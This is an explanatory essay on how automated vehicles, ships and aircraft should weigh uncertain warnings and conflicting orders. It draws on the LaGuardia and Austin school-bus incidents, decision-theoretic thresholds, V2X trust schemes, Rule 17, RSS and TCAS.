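"Stop, stop, stop" specifies only an action, and the turret operator's account shows the harm in not naming who should take it. On a frequency that many crews share, everyone who hears an order without a name has to guess whether it applies to them. Here the preceding words were for an aircraft, which made the order seem meant for someone other than the truck's crew. The truck covered about 65 metres while the crew did not know the order was theirs. Saying the call sign takes about half a second.

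The order also left out the danger, even though it contradicted Truck 1's permission to cross. Adding "aircraft landing" would have given the crew a reason to believe the order and something to look for. It would also have helped if they could no longer stop, because a driver who knows what is coming can choose another way to avoid it.

An order to stop is only right for a limited time. Stopping was safe while Truck 1 could still halt short of the runway, but a few seconds later, braking would have left it stopped in the aircraft's path. The order therefore needs a deadline, which can be a time or a place, as in "stop before the runway".

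The warning "Truck 1, stop before the runway, aircraft landing" includes the addressee, the action, the stopping point and the danger. It takes about three seconds to say, so the order of the words matters when only twelve seconds are left. Because the call sign and "stop" come first, the driver can start braking within the first second and hear the reason while the truck slows.

Machines can send each other all four items in a few thousandths of a second, but the receiver must be able to interpret them. A position is of little use to a machine that doesn't know its own. A deadline is useful only if the two machines' clocks agree or the message states how old it is. A machine that receives an order with no addressee needs a rule for deciding whether to obey it, based on how likely the order is to apply to it and what it would lose by obeying.

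### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

Let p be the probability that a warning is true, L the loss if the harm happens, e the share of that loss that acting would avert, and F the cost of acting needlessly. If the warning is true, acting saves eL. If it is false, acting costs F. On average, acting is worthwhile when

p × eL > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F/(F + eL)

The probability p that a warning is true depends on both the detector and how common the hazard is. Suppose a detector checks the road repeatedly, and a hazard is present in 1 of every 100,000 checks. It detects 99% of real hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks when the road is safe. In 10 million checks, it detects 99 of the 100 hazards and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 10,100 alarms are true, so p is about 1%.

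A warning that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can still justify a mild response. Suppose the failure would cause a loss L of 1,000 and acting would prevent half of it (e = 0.5), or 500. Slowing gently does little harm if the alarm is false (F = 1), so it is worthwhile if the probability p that the warning is true exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2%. Here p is 1%, so the car should slow down. Hard braking may cause a collision from behind, so its F is 10 and p would have to exceed 10/510, or about 2%, which means one alarm from this detector does not justify it.

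The share e falls as the obstacle gets closer. The car from the previous section is travelling at 20 metres per second, and we assume that the loss is proportional to the energy of the impact. Gentle slowing at 2 m/s² then averts 1% of the loss for each metre left before the obstacle, up to 100 metres. Hard braking at 8 m/s² averts 4% per metre, up to 25 metres. The table leaves out the delay before the brakes engage.

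| Distance | Time to collision | Loss averted by gentle slowing | p needed | Loss averted by hard braking | p needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 5 s | 100% | 0.10% | 100% | 0.99% |
| 50 m | 2.5 s | 50% | 0.20% | 100% | 0.99% |
| 25 m | 1.25 s | 25% | 0.40% | 100% | 0.99% |
| 10 m | 0.5 s | 10% | 0.99% | 40% | 2.4% |
| 5 m | 0.25 s | 5% | 2.0% | 20% | 4.8% |

With p at 0.98%, gentle slowing is worthwhile until the car is about 10 metres away. Closer than that, the warning is just as likely to be true, but acting on it would prevent too little of the loss to be worthwhile. Hard braking is not quite worthwhile even at 25 metres, where it would prevent the whole loss.

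An alarm from a second detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes multiplies the odds that the hazard is real by 0.99/0.001, or 990, which raises p from about 1% to 91%. Hard braking is then justified at every distance in the table. But the second alarm takes time to arrive. A car that keeps its speed from 50 metres has only 1.25 seconds before it must brake hard to stop, while one that slows gently from the start has 1.83 seconds, so slowing gently also gives the system more time to check the warning. The second alarm raises p by less if the same objects, such as a metal sign, can confuse both detectors.

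A fixed alarm threshold cannot fit every situation, because these values differ from place to place. Outside a school at the end of the day, the hazard might be present in 1 of every 1,000 moments, and one alarm from the same detector would then be true half the time. On an empty road, the harm from hard braking might be 2 instead of 10, and a p of 0.2% would be enough to justify braking at 25 metres.

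The rule also covers orders that don't name a recipient. A truck that stops on a taxiway loses a few seconds, say an F of 1. Being hit by a landing aircraft might be a loss of 10,000, and early braking averts all of it, so the truck should stop if there is more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the order applies to it. Any vehicle heading for a runway can safely assume that an unaddressed "stop" is meant for it, but an aircraft about to lift off cannot, because its F is far higher.

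### Checking a message from another machine

When a warning comes by radio from another car or a roadside unit (a fixed transmitter with its own sensors), the receiver has to estimate p for a sender it has probably never encountered.

A valid digital signature shows that a certified device sent a warning and that nobody altered it on the way. The sender computes the signature from the message with a secret key, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key that a trusted authority has certified. The signature doesn't show that the warning is true. A certified car with a faulty camera can sign a false warning, and an intruder who controls a certified car can sign any message.

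Reputation schemes score a sender by its past reports. One simple score is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), where r is the number of reports that turned out true and s the number that turned out false. Eight true reports and no false ones give 0.9, and a stranger starts at 0.5. But emergency warnings usually pass between strangers. Many designs also have cars change their identifiers regularly to prevent tracking, which erases the record. And an attacker can earn a good score with true reports before sending a false warning.

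Majority voting compares reports from several senders. If three cars each report correctly 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. Three cars that repeat the same original message provide no more evidence than one, and an attacker with several identities can create a majority alone. Voting also tends to reject the most valuable warnings, which are about hazards that only one camera can see.

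The receiving car can also compare the message with its own sensors. If the reported object should be in plain view, and the sensors miss only 1 object in 100, an empty view cuts the odds that the object exists about a hundredfold. If the object is supposed to be behind a building, an empty view is not evidence against it. The check is weakest for hidden objects, which is where the car most needs outside help.

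Wang, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *ITS Fairy*, built a service for those cases. Connected cars regularly broadcast their own positions and the objects that their sensors detect. A server combines these broadcasts and looks for objects near a car that the car has not reported itself. For each one it calculates how close the two will come within 10 seconds if both keep their speed and direction. With r as the relative position and u the relative velocity, the closest approach is at time

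t* = −(r · u)/(u · u)

and the separation at that time is |r + u·t*|. If this is less than 5 metres, the server sends the car the object's position, speed, heading, size and time stamps. It sends no order. The car adds the object to its own map, and its usual collision avoidance software decides what to do.

In the simulated tests, cars met at a lane merge or at a crossing where buildings blocked their view. The tests measured the lowest time to closest approach in each encounter after a car's software had registered both vehicles. At the merge, the median without the service was 0.08 seconds or less at speeds from 40 to 120 km/h. With the service, it was between 7.5 and 9.5 seconds at speeds up to 70 km/h and 3.8 seconds at 120 km/h. Trips through the merge took 11 to 47% less time on average, because cars with the service adjusted their speed early, while those without it braked late and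 hard. The simulation repeated fixed routes at fixed speeds, so the results are better evidence that the mechanism works than of how well it would perform in traffic.

Wang and colleagues also dropped some of the service's messages at random. When the server checked for missing objects ten times a second, losing 80% of the messages made almost no difference. At one check a second, the same loss removed most of the benefit at 100 and 120 km/h. This is because the chance of losing every message in a three-second period is about 1 in 800 at ten messages a second, but about 1 in 2 at one message a second. The test did not imitate real radio losses, which tend to come in bursts, or include false messages.

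*COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a system designed at Fudan University, gives the roadside unit much more power. Automated cars send their planned paths to the unit, which predicts how everyone in the area will move over the next three seconds. It looks for collisions, cars about to run a stop signal, and cars that would block one another or stall. It sends a replacement path to any car it classifies as unsafe, and the car follows that path. Control is central because two cars that each brake sensibly can end up waiting for each other forever, and neither has a wide enough view to settle who goes first.

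The team tested COSAFE in simulation with seven driving systems. Safety violations fell by 88% on average, and a combined driving score rose by 70%. The unit's judgement of which cars were unsafe had an F3 score of 0.93. This measure weighs a missed unsafe car much more heavily than a needless override, so it is a poor guide to how often needless overrides occurred. A unit that caught 99% of unsafe cars would still score 0.93 if 40% of the cars it overrode had been safe.

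A false object in the Fairy's system can make a car slow down or stop, as a real one would, while a false path in COSAFE could steer the car. The car in the Fairy's system deletes objects more than a second old, so an attacker has to keep sending them. COSAFE's safety argument depends on the unit having an accurate picture of the traffic, so an intruder in the unit would invalidate it for every car in range. Sending information instead of orders limits the damage to actions the receiver would choose itself, but gives up the coordination that COSAFE provides.

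False warnings cause needless braking, which in dense traffic can lead to a rear-end collision. An attacker can also send enough false warnings to make the true ones useless. In the earlier example, false alarms came in 1 of 1,000 safe moments, and p was about 1%. If an attacker raises the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100, p falls to 0.1%, below the 0.2% that justifies even gentle slowing at 50 metres. The receiver's best policy is then to ignore the channel, including the real warnings. Signatures are valuable mainly against this attack, because they let receivers block a sender that floods them.

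False reassurance is even more dangerous. A false message that a hazard has gone can cause a car to drop a precaution it has already taken, and the message need not come from an attacker.

### The Austin school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road.

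A Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The car's own first response was correct, and the message that overturned it was wrong. The car's question may have contributed to the error because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so the car could not tell which part "no" referred to. Counting other drivers' actions as votes would not have helped, since four human drivers had already passed the bus when the answer came. The section on handovers covers how many cars one assistant can reasonably serve.

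Waymo cars had been passing school buses before this, for a different reason. According to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a feature keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and they set off again. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. By 17 November 2025, it had installed a fix in all 3,067 vehicles, meant to make them give priority to staying stopped.

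The Austin incident came eight weeks later. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has solved the problem. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the date of the fix, and it wants to establish why. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that 2,895 vehicles are under review and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

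### How much proof it should take to lift a precaution

Both kinds of incident suggest that a message urging caution should need less proof than one lifting it. This also follows from the decision rule, with no extra principle. Suppose passing a loading school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly. The car should wait whenever the chance that the bus is loading exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If the car has seen no bus and starts with a chance of 1 in 100,000, a warning has to raise the odds a hundredfold to make it stop. If its cameras already put the chance at 95%, a message has to cut the odds 19,000-fold before the car may go.

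Suppose the remote assistant correctly answers "No" for 99 of 100 buses that are not loading and mistakenly answers "No" for 1 of 100 that are. A "No" then cuts the odds that the bus is loading 99-fold, so the chance falls from 95% to 16%. The car should drive on only if passing a loading bus is less than about five times as bad as a needless wait. A second assistant who independently gave the same answer would bring the chance down to 0.2%, still above the limit of 1 in 1,000. Camera images of the stop arms folding back would be better evidence than either answer, because they would show a change in the bus itself.

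At LaGuardia, the clearance to cross lifted a precaution, but the red lights contradicted it. If the crew had waited for the lights to go out, the truck would have stood still for 17 seconds after its clearance, and the aircraft would have passed before the truck reached the runway. That is a small delay for the extra proof, even for a fire truck answering a call. The section on collision alerts discusses which of two conflicting commands should win.

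The radar system followed the opposite policy. It required confident tracks before alerting controllers, so it did not alert them to a cluster of echoes beside an active runway. If it had alerted on every unclear echo near a runway, it would have sounded for each group of waiting vehicles, and controllers might have started to ignore it, as operators do during alarm floods in industrial plants. An alert that interrupts a busy controller has a higher F than a light that delays a driver by a few seconds, so it makes sense to require more evidence for it. At LaGuardia, improving the evidence with transponders was a better remedy than alerting on weaker evidence.

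Cars that need little proof before acting cautiously will also sometimes wait for no reason. Neither the NTSB's account nor the recall report counts how often Waymo cars did this, so nobody outside the company can tell how much more unnecessary waiting a stricter rule would cause. A stationary car may block a bus or an ambulance, which is why Waymo built the feature that went wrong. Anyone who can easily send false warnings can also exploit the rule to delay cars. If each of 3,000 cars received one false warning a day and took five minutes to clear it, the fleet would lose 250 hours of driving daily.

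Designers can limit this by requiring stronger proof for more drastic responses. A single unsigned message might be enough to make a car slow slightly, while a full stop in moving traffic should require a signature and some support from the car's own sensors. Like the Fairy's objects, a precaution based only on a message can expire unless the sender repeats the message. A precaution based on the car's own cameras, like the stop for the bus, should last until the cameras show that the reason for it has gone.

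Where stopping is dangerous, as in the fast lane, a message that would make the car stop needs more proof than one that would not.

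## The duty to avoid harm that someone else is causing

Sometimes a warning is about a danger that someone else is causing. A ship may have priority over another that is failing to turn away, or a driver with a green light may meet a car running a red one. The party with priority can wait for the other to correct the mistake, but both suffer if the correction never comes. Acting is also risky, because the other may correct the mistake at the same moment and the two actions may conflict.

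### The three stages of Rule 17

The international collision regulations for ships, agreed in 1972, give each of two crossing ships a role. When two motor ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side is the give-way vessel and must keep clear. The other is the stand-on vessel. FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)* reproduces the rule for the stand-on vessel as it appears in US law. Its duties change with the behaviour of the give-way vessel:

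| Situation | Stand-on vessel |
|---|---|
| The give-way vessel can still be expected to keep clear | Must keep its course and speed |
| The give-way vessel is plainly not taking appropriate action | May manoeuvre to avoid the collision |
| The give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone | Must do whatever will best help to avoid it |

The stand-on vessel's duty to hold course helps the officer on the give-way vessel, who can plan a turn only if the other ship's movement is predictable. The stand-on vessel's duty to act begins once the give-way vessel can no longer avoid the collision alone. By then, a slow-turning stand-on vessel, such as a loaded ore carrier, may also be unable to prevent the collision alone, so its only chance to do so may be to act earlier, as the rules permit.

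Under Rule 17, a stand-on vessel that uses this permission must also not turn to port (left) for a ship on its own port side, if circumstances allow. The give-way vessel is on that side and should normally be turning to starboard to pass behind, so turning to port would take the stand-on vessel towards it.

Craig Allen, a law professor and retired US Coast Guard officer, writes in the trade magazine Professional Mariner that before 1972 an officer facing an inattentive ship was not permitted to change course until the other ship could no longer avoid a collision alone. Many officers used a 1947 handbook to work out when that was.

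### Two turns towards the same water

On 29 August 2020 the container ship MSC Apollo, arriving at the Chinese port of Tianjin, collided with the ore carrier FMG Sydney, which was leaving. In *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death*, Bozzi (2024) reconstructs the collision from the court's findings. Twelve minutes before impact, the ships were on course to pass too close to each other. Apollo had Sydney on its starboard side, so it had to keep clear.

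Apollo's crew should have made one large, early turn to starboard. Instead they made four small turns to port, the first of 10 degrees and the others of 5, which put the ship on course to cross about 370 metres ahead of Sydney. The court's nautical assessors, experienced mariners who advise the judge, put the minimum safe distance for crossing ahead at one nautical mile (1,852 metres). Sydney's crew responded to Apollo's second and third turns by turning to starboard. Apollo's crew noticed and concluded that Sydney's crew meant to pass behind them.

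Three and a half minutes before impact, Sydney turned further to starboard to let Apollo pass on its port side. Apollo also turned to starboard, which suited that plan, but its master then proposed by radio that the ships pass starboard to starboard, and Apollo began to turn to port. The masters contradicted each other over the radio until about a minute and a half before impact, when Sydney's master ordered the rudder hard to starboard. Because the ships were approaching almost head-on, Sydney's right turn and Apollo's left turn took them both to the same side.

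Mondaq's *FMG Hong Kong Shipping Ltd v Owners of the MSC APOLLO* reports that the judge found Apollo entirely to blame for its collision with Sydney. Apollo's owners had argued that Sydney could have prevented the collision by turning to port. The assessors advised that, with two minutes left, the only evasive action Sydney could take was to turn hard to starboard, and Rule 17 did not allow a turn to port. The Court of Appeal agreed to hear an appeal only on whether the rule for ships meeting head-on should have applied instead.

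Sydney's crew did nothing wrong in the judge's view, but Apollo's crew misread their first turn. When the stand-on vessel moves early, the other crew can lose the steady course they should be planning around. Allen gives the older example of the liners Andrea Doria and Stockholm, which collided off Nantucket in 1956, killing 52 people. The Andrea Doria's captain ordered a full turn to the left, and the two ships may have manoeuvred into the collision.

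### How courts read "may"

Courts have treated the permission to act as close to a duty. In The Achilleus, an English case from 1985 that Bozzi cites, the stand-on vessel bore 30% of the blame because its crew should have noticed, well before reversing the engines, that the other ship was not giving way. Allen reports that other courts have faulted stand-on vessels for failing to act when a reasonably prudent mariner would have.

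Acting early also needs a justification. Bozzi lists three conditions: the danger must be immediate and clear, the action must be reasonably likely to avoid it, and the departure from the rules must go no further than necessary. Judges apply these conditions leniently when someone else's mistake has forced an officer to decide quickly. The judges require very clear proof of fault, and will excuse an officer who turns out to have "acted too soon or waited too long".

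Courts have been less forgiving where the rules required both ships to turn. The Kiveli and the Afina I met head-on, and the Kiveli's turn to port was the immediate cause of their collision. According to vLex's *Monford Management Ltd v Afina Navigation Ltd*, the court still held the Afina I 20% responsible because it should have turned to starboard earlier.

### Programming the rule

A program needs conditions it can test, but Rule 17 mostly relies on judgement. *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations* (Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel, 2022) lists phrases that the regulations leave the navigator to interpret, including "early", "substantial", "as soon as it becomes apparent" and "if the circumstances of the case admit".

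It is easiest to calculate when the duty to act begins, but the program would need data on how tightly the other ship can turn, which, as Allen points out, varies with its load, the wind and the depth of the water. It is harder to calculate when a failure to give way becomes "apparent", because that depends partly on what the other crew intends. Sydney's radar showed Apollo crossing ahead, but Sydney's master kept assuming that Apollo would obey the rules and pass behind, and the court accepted this as reasonable in the confusion. A program that only extended the radar tracks would have concluded sooner that Apollo was not giving way, and might then have turned while Apollo's crew could still correct their course.

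A fixed threshold would also lead some crews to stop giving way to an autonomous ship if they knew that it always turned away with four minutes left. A US appeals court warned in 1958 that navigation would become "a game of bluff" if ships with priority had to guess whether others would obey.

Fixed emergency manoeuvres have been tried with human crews. Commander Davis Lott of the US Navy, who wrote the 1947 handbook, wanted captains to know in advance what the other ship would do, and he recommended a turn to the right in most situations. Allen accepts such rules only as guidelines, because no formula covers every combination of wind, shallow water and third ships. Even slowing down is not a reliable default. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study cited by Allen found that reversing the engines at full power is "an extremely ineffective means of avoiding collision".

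Many of the early collision avoidance programs that Hannaford and colleagues reviewed handle only one other ship at a time, but Apollo's crew was dealing with three ships besides Sydney. Hannaford and colleagues also surveyed licensed deck officers, who generally opposed adding numbers to the regulations. The officers preferred small changes to terms and definitions, and wanted autonomous ships to be identifiable to others.

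The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has left the judgements in place. Its voluntary safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships took effect on 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the agency expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. A working group on a trial phase is due to resume in December 2026. The ship classification society DNV notes in its summary, *IMO MSC 111* (2026), that the 2032 date may slip.

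IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) tells autonomous ships to follow the existing collision regulations. Avoiding action should be timely and not create another situation with an intolerable risk to any ship or to the marine environment. The navigation chapter gives no distances or times that a programmer could use to determine when a ship may take avoiding action. It does require a simple override that is independent of the navigation system and takes effect immediately.

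DNV adds that a human master remains responsible and must be able to intervene, though not necessarily from on board. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026), working from a late draft, finds this hard to reconcile with the code's definition of "autonomous" as acting without human intervention. The requirement is useful under Rule 17 because ships often have minutes to consult a person, while cars seldom do.

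### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out to give cars a rule precise enough to program. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems. They observe that no car can be guaranteed never to be in an accident, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it. They therefore promise only that a car following their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), will never *cause* an accident.

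The best-known part is the safe following distance. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The model assumes that the front car may brake as hard as b_max. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during its response time and then brakes by at least b_min. The safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

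or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance in the worst case, and the last is the front car's.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or just over 29 metres. With a human response time of 1.5 seconds it would be about 60 metres. The two cars 15 metres apart in the earlier example had an infinite time to collision, but by this formula they are dangerously close. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, with different values for human drivers, automated drivers and wet roads.

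When the distance becomes unsafe, each car has a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time, then must brake by at least *b_min*. The front car must not brake harder than *b_max*. Similar limits apply to sideways movement, and a collision is possible only if the cars are too close in both directions. If both cars respond properly, they cannot collide. After a crash, any car that broke its limits is responsible.

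Under RSS, right of way "is given, not taken", so a car with priority need not hold its course and speed as a ship with priority must under Rule 17. If another car runs a red light, the automated car must brake if it has time to stop, or it shares responsibility for the crash. Cars can do this more safely than ships because they brake well and braking in lane rarely conflicts with the other driver's actions. When somebody cuts in too closely, the car behind must also brake at no less than a set rate, even though the other driver is at fault.

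The 2017 text has four rules, covering following distance, cutting in, right of way and places with a blocked view. A later version added a fifth, which requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The car may break a traffic rule to do this, for example by crossing a solid line onto an empty hard shoulder.

The condition in the fifth rule also forbids a car to cause a lesser accident to avoid a worse one. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 20 metres from a stalled truck. Even with full braking at 8 m/s², it would hit the truck at about 9 metres per second. If it swerved, it might only scrape a car in the next lane, but RSS requires it to stay in its lane and brake. Mobileye argued that software cannot reliably judge which accident is less serious, since there may be a baby in the back of the car it would scrape.

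The ban allows some extra harm in order to keep the danger away from people who had no part in creating it. Maritime law is unsettled on the related question of whether a ship may break the rules merely to soften a collision. Bozzi finds little authority on this, and the court in The Khedive, a nineteenth-century case, did not accept that excuse. The section on road vehicles covers the choice between impacts.

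### Does the model prevent harm or only assign blame?

A car can follow the first four rules and still crash when others don't. If the front car of the two 29 metres apart brakes at 9 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car responds after half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², as the formula requires, but still hits it at about 5 metres per second. Under RSS the front car is responsible because it braked harder than the limit, but assigning responsibility doesn't protect the passengers. A manufacturer could report that its cars had never caused an accident even though they kept having accidents of this kind.

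Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a stricter standard would prevent cars from driving at all. They also reject proving safety by counting accidents. To show a fatality rate of one per billion hours, a manufacturer would need about a billion hours of driving, roughly 30 billion miles, and would have to start again after every software change. A formal rule lets anyone check a car's decisions one at a time.

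The fifth rule handles the example better. If the rear car can brake at 8 m/s², it can stop with more than 13 metres to spare, and the rule requires it to. But the rule is harder to verify than the others. Checking a following distance takes one formula, while showing that a car "could have avoided" a crash requires searching for a way out, which a planner may miss.

The proof also covers only the car's decisions. It does not apply when the car's sensors have missed the vehicle ahead, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat as a separate problem with its own tests. An accident record is still the only way to find out whether the assumed braking limits match how people drive.

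### Duty of care and the last clear chance

Both rules build on older legal ideas, including the duty of care, which is an obligation to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm. This duty applies even when the other person is behaving badly, so a driver who sees a pedestrian crossing against the lights still has to brake.

Common law courts once refused any compensation to people whose own carelessness had contributed to their injury. The doctrine of last clear chance, which softened this rule, is usually traced to *Davies v Mann*, an English case of 1842. The owner of a donkey had left it on a road with its front feet tied, and a wagon coming downhill too fast ran it over. The owner won despite being careless, because the wagon driver could have avoided the donkey by driving with ordinary care.

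Most courts have since replaced this all-or-nothing choice with percentage shares of responsibility, as in the Afina I case. But who could still have prevented the harm continues to affect the shares. The last stage of Rule 17 and the fifth rule of RSS apply the same principle before a collision, by requiring a party that can still help prevent it to act.

Automation changes who has the last chance to prevent a crash. In the earlier braking example, an automatic brake could still stop the car at a distance where a warned driver could not. When a careless person and an automated car are about to collide, the car will often be the last one able to prevent it. Its duties would then grow with its abilities. This would save lives, but it would also give impatient drivers a reason to cut in front of automated cars. The appeals court feared a similar effect among ships.

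### Should existing law decide emergencies?

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, and colleagues argue that automated cars need no new ethics for emergencies, because traffic law sets out what road users owe each other. If someone breaks that law and endangers an automated car, the car should try to avoid a crash, if necessary by crossing a line or leaving its lane. It still owes its usual duties to everyone else, so it may not escape by hitting a cyclist who was riding correctly. This conclusion is close to the fifth rule of RSS, but the reasoning behind it is different.

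The argument has practical advantages. Legislatures and courts made these rules in public, other road users already expect drivers to follow them, and a court will apply them after a crash anyway. Shipping has also put autonomous ships under its existing collision regulations.

The law's standards assume a person who must act quickly. In maritime cases, courts excuse an officer who lacked "perfect nerve and presence of mind" because there was no time for a considered decision. Engineers have months to decide how a car's emergency software should respond. An automated car should therefore have the same legal duties as a person, without the allowances for haste, though nobody has yet settled how much more care that requires. Traffic law also gives little guidance on how to weigh small risks to several people, such as when a car passes closer to a cyclist to give a pedestrian more room.

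### Machines that only witness the danger

Sometimes a machine is in no danger and has done nothing to create any. The driverless car in Austin was briefly in this position while other cars passed the school bus. So was the human driver of Truck 7 at LaGuardia.

Suppose a driverless taxi has stopped at a crossing for a pedestrian. A car in the next lane is 45 metres from the crossing, approaching at 15 metres per second with no sign of slowing. The taxi can sound its horn, pull across the next lane to block the car, or do nothing.

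If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs about 37 metres to stop. The horn therefore has to sound within about half a second. It might also stop the pedestrian before she walks out from in front of the taxi. But it could equally make her freeze in the car's path, because a horn doesn't indicate what to do.

Blocking the lane would put the taxi's own passengers in the path of the approaching car. RSS rules it out here because, with the same values as before and a human response time, the safe distance to a stationary car is about 57 metres, so a taxi that pulled out at 45 metres would be responsible for the crash. Beyond 57 metres, the taxi could block the lane without forcing a collision, and doing so might be justified to protect someone lying injured in the road.

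The decision rule from the previous section, p > F/(F + eL), shows how much the options differ in the certainty they need. The costs here are illustrative, with a loss L of 1,000 if the car hits the pedestrian:

| Response | Cost if mistaken (F) | Share of harm averted (e) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a radio alert | 0.05 | 10% | 0.05% |
| Sound the horn | 0.5 | 30% | 0.17% |
| Block the lane | 100 | 60% | 14% |

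About 1% of the alarms from the detector in the previous section are true, so a single alarm would justify the alert and the horn but not the block.

The law requires less than this of human bystanders. In England and most US states, a person who did not create a danger and has no special relationship with the victim need not help, even when helping would be easy. But Vermont can fine people who fail to give reasonable help to someone in grave danger, and in Germany such a failure is a crime if the person could have helped without serious risk.

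The duty is much stronger at sea. Halog, in *The Duty to Render Assistance at Sea for Unmanned Ships*, traces it to treaties and custom and examines whether a ship without a crew can fulfil it. The IMO decided in June 2025 that unmanned ships should be able to help people in distress, according to Marine Link's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025). Under its code, these ships should now have rescue equipment that people can use safely with no crew present, a safe place on board for those rescued, and a way for them to talk to the control centre ashore.

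The usual reasons for a limited duty on land are that it protects people's freedom, that rescuers may get hurt, and that it is hard to say which of fifty bystanders should have acted. The concern for freedom hardly applies to a machine, and warning others by horn or radio carries little risk. Deciding who should act is easier for machines than for a crowd, because a manufacturer or regulator can set the rule in advance, for example that the nearest vehicle with a clear view gives the warning. Without such a rule, ten cars might sound their horns at once, or each might leave it to the others, as also happens in teams of AI software agents.

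Even an easy duty causes problems when thousands of vehicles carry it out. Frequent false alarms would teach people to ignore car horns, and a duty to pass on alerts would make every car report what it observes about strangers. People might also rely on the warnings and look less carefully themselves. A duty to warn only when a collision with a person is seconds away, and the machine can do so without endangering anyone, avoids most of these problems.

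That duty has to apply while there is still time to avoid the harm. Hill Dickinson's *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd* describes a collision in which the pilot and port control, which was not on either ship, advised the Ever Smart to turn hard to starboard about 30 seconds before it hit the Alexandra 1. A car would have had plenty of time to turn, but the Ever Smart could not turn fast enough.

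## Conflicting orders in the air: collision alerts against controllers

The MSC Apollo and the FMG Sydney collided after their crews misread each other's intentions. Airliners carry equipment that guards against this by giving the two crews coordinated orders. But pilots also take orders from air traffic controllers, who may not know what the equipment has told them to do. When the controller's order conflicts with the equipment's, the pilot has a few seconds to choose between them.

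### How the collision avoidance system works

Controllers normally keep airliners at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) apart in height or several nautical miles apart horizontally. If that separation is lost, the last resort is the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), of which TCAS II is the established type. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, ACAS works independently of everything on the ground. It does not take into account the controller's clearance, the pilots' intentions or the autopilot's settings.

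About once a second, the system queries nearby aircraft through their transponders, which are radios that reply automatically. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. The system can estimate direction only roughly, so it uses direction mainly to show traffic on a cockpit display. It normally tracks aircraft within 14 nautical miles (26 km). It cannot detect aircraft without a working transponder.

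The system then works out the time to closest approach. It assumes the worst case, that the two aircraft are on a collision course, so this time is the distance r divided by the closing speed c. As with the two cars 15 metres apart, the figure is misleading when the gap closes slowly. If one aircraft overtakes another at a speed difference of 20 knots, they would be only 360 metres apart when the time fell to 35 seconds, and a slight turn could bring them together. TCAS II therefore uses a modified time:

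τ = (r − D²/r)/c

The distance D increases with altitude. At cruising altitude it is 1.1 nautical miles, and the overtaking aircraft gets its alert at 1.2 nautical miles (2.2 km). For two airliners flying towards each other at 460 knots each, the correction only moves the alert from 8.9 to 9.1 nautical miles.

An alert also requires the two aircraft to be close in height, or on course to reach the same height soon. The guide gives these thresholds:

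| Own altitude | Traffic advisory at | Resolution advisory at | D for resolution advisory | Height difference that counts as close | Vertical gap the system aims for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | None | None | None | None |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 nmi | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| Up to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 nmi | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 nmi | 600 ft | 350 ft |
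| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 nmi | 600 ft | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 nmi | 700 ft | 600 ft |
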